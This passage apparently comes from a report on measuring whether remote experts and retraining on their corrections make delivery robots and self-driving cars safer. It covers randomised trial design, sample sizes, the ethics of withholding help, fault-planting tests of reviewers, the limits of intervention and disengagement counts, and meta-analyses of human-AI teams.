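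In randomised review, software randomly decides whether each flagged run gets an expert. The two groups then differ only by chance at the start, which makes this the strongest design for measuring the effect of live help. The company has to count every run in its assigned group, even if no expert was free to answer. Dropping unanswered calls would remove the busiest and perhaps most difficult hours from only one group.

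Randomising single runs can still mislead. If experts answer half the usual calls during the trial, they may be less tired and more careful than in normal service. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomising single decisions gives biased results when people gradually come to trust software too much, start to ignore its alerts or learn when to rely on it. The company can reduce this problem by randomising whole shifts or depots.

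The company should also keep the policy fixed during the trial. If engineers retrain it on the experts' corrections, runs without an expert will improve too, and the comparison won't measure that benefit.

### How many runs a trial needs

To detect a change in the failure rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 2% to 1%, this comes to about 2,300 runs per group.

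A trial that assigns whole robots to the groups needs more, because runs on the same robot tend to resemble each other. With 50 runs per robot and a correlation of 0.02, the company has to multiply the number by

$$1+(50-1)\times 0.02 = 1.98,$$

which gives about 4,600 runs per group. That means 92 robots in each group for a week, nearly the whole fleet of 200. Longer trials help less than they seem to. Over four weeks, each robot makes 200 runs, but the company still needs 58 robots per group. However long the trial lasts, it cannot manage with fewer than about 46, if the correlation stays the same.

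Someone also has to judge the outcomes. At 400 reviews a week, 9,200 runs would take 23 weeks.

If calls affect only flagged runs, the company can save most of this work by randomising and judging only those runs. Without help, 24% of flagged runs fail. With help, about 26 in 500 fail, or 5.1%: 18 that the help doesn't rescue and about 8 that it spoils. If the runs are independent, the company needs only about 50 flagged runs per group to detect a difference this large. But a trial this small would provide little evidence about rare harm, because 50 assisted runs without an injury would still be consistent with an injury rate of up to 6%.

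### When the company cannot withhold help

Withholding expert help to create a comparison group is unethical if a failure could seriously injure someone and the company has good reason to think an expert could prevent it. Pedestrians have not agreed to take part in such a trial, either. A short trial is easier to justify when a failure means a parcel left at the wrong door, because the company can compensate the customer.

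If there are too few experts to answer every call, some runs will go without help anyway. Drawing lots among equally urgent calls is fair and gives the company a randomised comparison of runs with and without help. The company can also add help rather than withhold it, by sending experts to a random half of the runs that scored just below the alarm's threshold.

Another option is to compare two safe procedures. For example, every car stopped at a school bus could wait until its own cameras show that the signals are off, while the company randomly assigns either one or two remote assistants to each question. The company can then count wrong answers without letting any car act on them.

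If even that is too risky, engineers can use replays, or compare runs just above the alarm's threshold with runs just below it. The two groups have almost the same risk, but only the runs above the threshold get help. A sudden drop in failures just above the threshold would suggest that the help works, at least for borderline runs. Whatever the design, someone outside the project should watch the results and be able to end the trial early.

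### Comparing corrections with other training data

To find out whether corrections lead to a better next model, a company has to compare them with other uses of the same money, because retraining on almost any relevant data may improve a policy. The alternatives include collecting more demonstrations, labelling the robots' runs as pass or fail, and letting the robots practise with an automatic judge.

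The same number of examples can cost different amounts, depending on the type of feedback. Suppose each task takes two minutes, an expert costs $40 an hour and a robot costs $10 an hour. A correction takes five minutes of both the expert's and the robot's time, including the time the expert spends watching, so it costs about $4.17. A pass/fail label takes one run and half a minute of the expert's time, so it costs about $0.67.

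| Training data | Expert time per example | Robot time per example | Examples for $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 1,200 |
| Corrections | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 480 |
| Pass/fail labels | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 3,000 |
| Practice with an automatic judge | None | 2 minutes | 6,000 |

A fair comparison would spend $2,000 on each kind of data, because corrections cost the most per example and comparing 480 examples of each kind would favour them. Engineers should start every policy from the same version and retrain one for just as long on the old data, to show how much of any improvement comes from further training alone. They would also need to train each policy several times, because one training run may turn out well by luck.

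Published comparisons rarely meet all these conditions. For example, in the comparisons by Zhai and colleagues and in the 96-robot study, the policies had different amounts of data.

The company then tests each policy without human help, on cases none of the policies trained on, and judges the results without knowing which policy produced them. It needs about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 90% from one of 80%. The answer may also change as a policy improves, since corrections may help most while it still makes mistakes it cannot recover from, and practice may help more once it usually succeeds.

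A better model leaves less for live experts to prevent, so the company cannot simply add the two benefits together. Suppose retraining cures the 50 weekly falls from kerbs, and the alarm still flags 60% of failures and as many sound runs as before:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| No live help | 200 failures | 150 failures |
| Live help | 106 failures | 81 failures |

Live help alone prevents 94 failures and the new model alone prevents 50, which add up to 144. Together, they prevent only 119.

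### Planting faults and timing their discovery

A company seldom knows exactly when real drift began, so it cannot easily measure how quickly its experts noticed. It can instead plant faults at known times and measure how long the experts take to notice them. Unlike a seeded case, which tests whether a reviewer catches one bad run, a planted fault affects many runs and tests everything from the choice of recordings to the engineers' diagnosis.

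The faults should resemble those the company fears. Software can shift the camera image in recordings, as if something had knocked the camera, or swap two addresses on the robot's map. The company can also announce a new building rule through its normal channels and include recordings of deliveries that break it, to find out whether reviewers have heard about the rule. Li and colleagues made robots go wrong in simulation by adding random errors to their movements, and had people steer other robots into awkward positions. They used these cases to test whether robots could recover, but a company could use similar ones to measure how long reviewers take to notice a fault.

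Teams that plant faults to measure how long reviewers take to notice them should do so only in recordings, simulators or closed test areas. A deliberate fault on a public road, such as a loosened brake, could injure someone.

Two teams then monitor the same recordings separately. One has only label-free alarms, automatic judges and customers' complaints, while the other also has expert verdicts. Neither knows which faults to expect or when. The company sets both teams' systems to the same false-alarm rate, since a team that raised an alarm every day would find every fault quickly.

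The average time to find a fault needs to include the faults a team never finds. Suppose one team finds six of ten faults, each after one week, and misses the other four, while the other team finds all ten, each after two weeks. The first team looks faster if the company averages only the faults it found. If the test lasts eight weeks and each missed fault counts as eight weeks, the first team's average is 3.8 weeks and the second team's is 2.

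Discovery times vary a lot by chance. If most faults are found early and a few take much longer, as in an exponential distribution, the company needs about 33 faults per team to have an 80% chance of detecting that experts halve the average delay. It may need fewer if both teams receive the same faults, because some faults are harder to find than others.

The time saved can be converted into failures prevented. A fault that doubles the fleet's failure rate causes 200 extra failures a week. If the team with experts finds it in 1.2 weeks and the other in 4, and engineers then take equally long to fix it, the experts prevent

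$$(4-1.2)\times 200 = 560$$

failures. Live help could mask the same fault, because a rescued run ends in success. The company should therefore log each rescue separately and include it when monitoring for drift.

### Why fewer interventions do not prove safety

The intervention rate depends on the experts as well as the machines, so a falling rate is not enough to show that a company's machines need less help. Suppose 2% of runs need help. Attentive experts catch 90% of these and step in needlessly on 1% of the others, so they intervene in 2.8% of runs. A year later, 2% of runs still need help, but the experts have grown complacent. They catch 60% of the runs that need help and step in needlessly on 0.5% of the others. The intervention rate has fallen by 39%, to 1.7%, while the share of runs that needed help and did not get it has quadrupled, from 0.2% to 0.8%.

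The rate also depends on procedure. For example, ARMADA's rewinding required extra interventions. In another test by Yu and colleagues, an operator with three robots supplied more than twice as much intervention data in the same time as an operator with one. The researchers counted this as a benefit because they wanted corrections for training.

California's disengagement counts have similar limits. In the 2010s, companies testing self-driving cars in the state began to report each year how often the self-driving mode ended because the technology failed or safe driving required a person to take control. Companies choose their own test roads and judge which takeovers meet the definition. A company could lower its count by testing in quiet suburbs or, more dangerously, by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. Many takeovers are also precautions, as Waymo's replays of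 its driving around Phoenix showed. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so counts from test drives are of little use for judging its service.

All seven companies refused to give the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey their remote-assistance rates, which would show how much the cars rely on people. Those rates would not reveal how often a car needed help but did not request it, or how often an assistant gave a wrong answer, so a company also has to audit random runs both with and without interventions. Its report should list failures by severity and state how many times people helped when needed, failed to help, and intervened unnecessarily.

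### Trials of people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments on whether people and AI do better together than alone. They used Hedges' $g$, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. Combinations did better than people alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than the better of the two alone ($g=-0.23$).

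*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people and AI together did better than the stronger of the two when that was the person ($g=0.46$), but worse when it was the AI ($g=-0.54$). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a task from the analysis in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. A person would get the same combined result by replacing the AI's answer with their own in 22% of cases chosen at random.

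The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss compared with the better partner in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone ($g=0.53$). In the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, the combinations did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone ($g=-0.35$, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

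Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which resembles calling in an expert only for runs the policy handles badly. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so this does not prove that dividing the work caused the better results. Results also varied widely between experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

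Better tools can help reviewers, but they don't always improve accuracy. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases in which the defendant had not responded. With AI assistance, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they worked 24 to 34% faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. A new display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. A company testing a new review screen should therefore compare reviewers' verdicts with known answers rather than rely on their speed or confidence.

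These experiments are a reason to test whether adding a person helps, but their average effects do not carry over to robots or cars. Most measured work on a screen, where the AI offered an answer and a person made the final choice. A robot acts first, and its supervisor may have only seconds to respond. A fleet owner also needs to know whether robots with experts on call fail less often than the same robots without them. The usual comparison with people working alone matters less, because the owner is not choosing between the robots and 125 full-time drivers.
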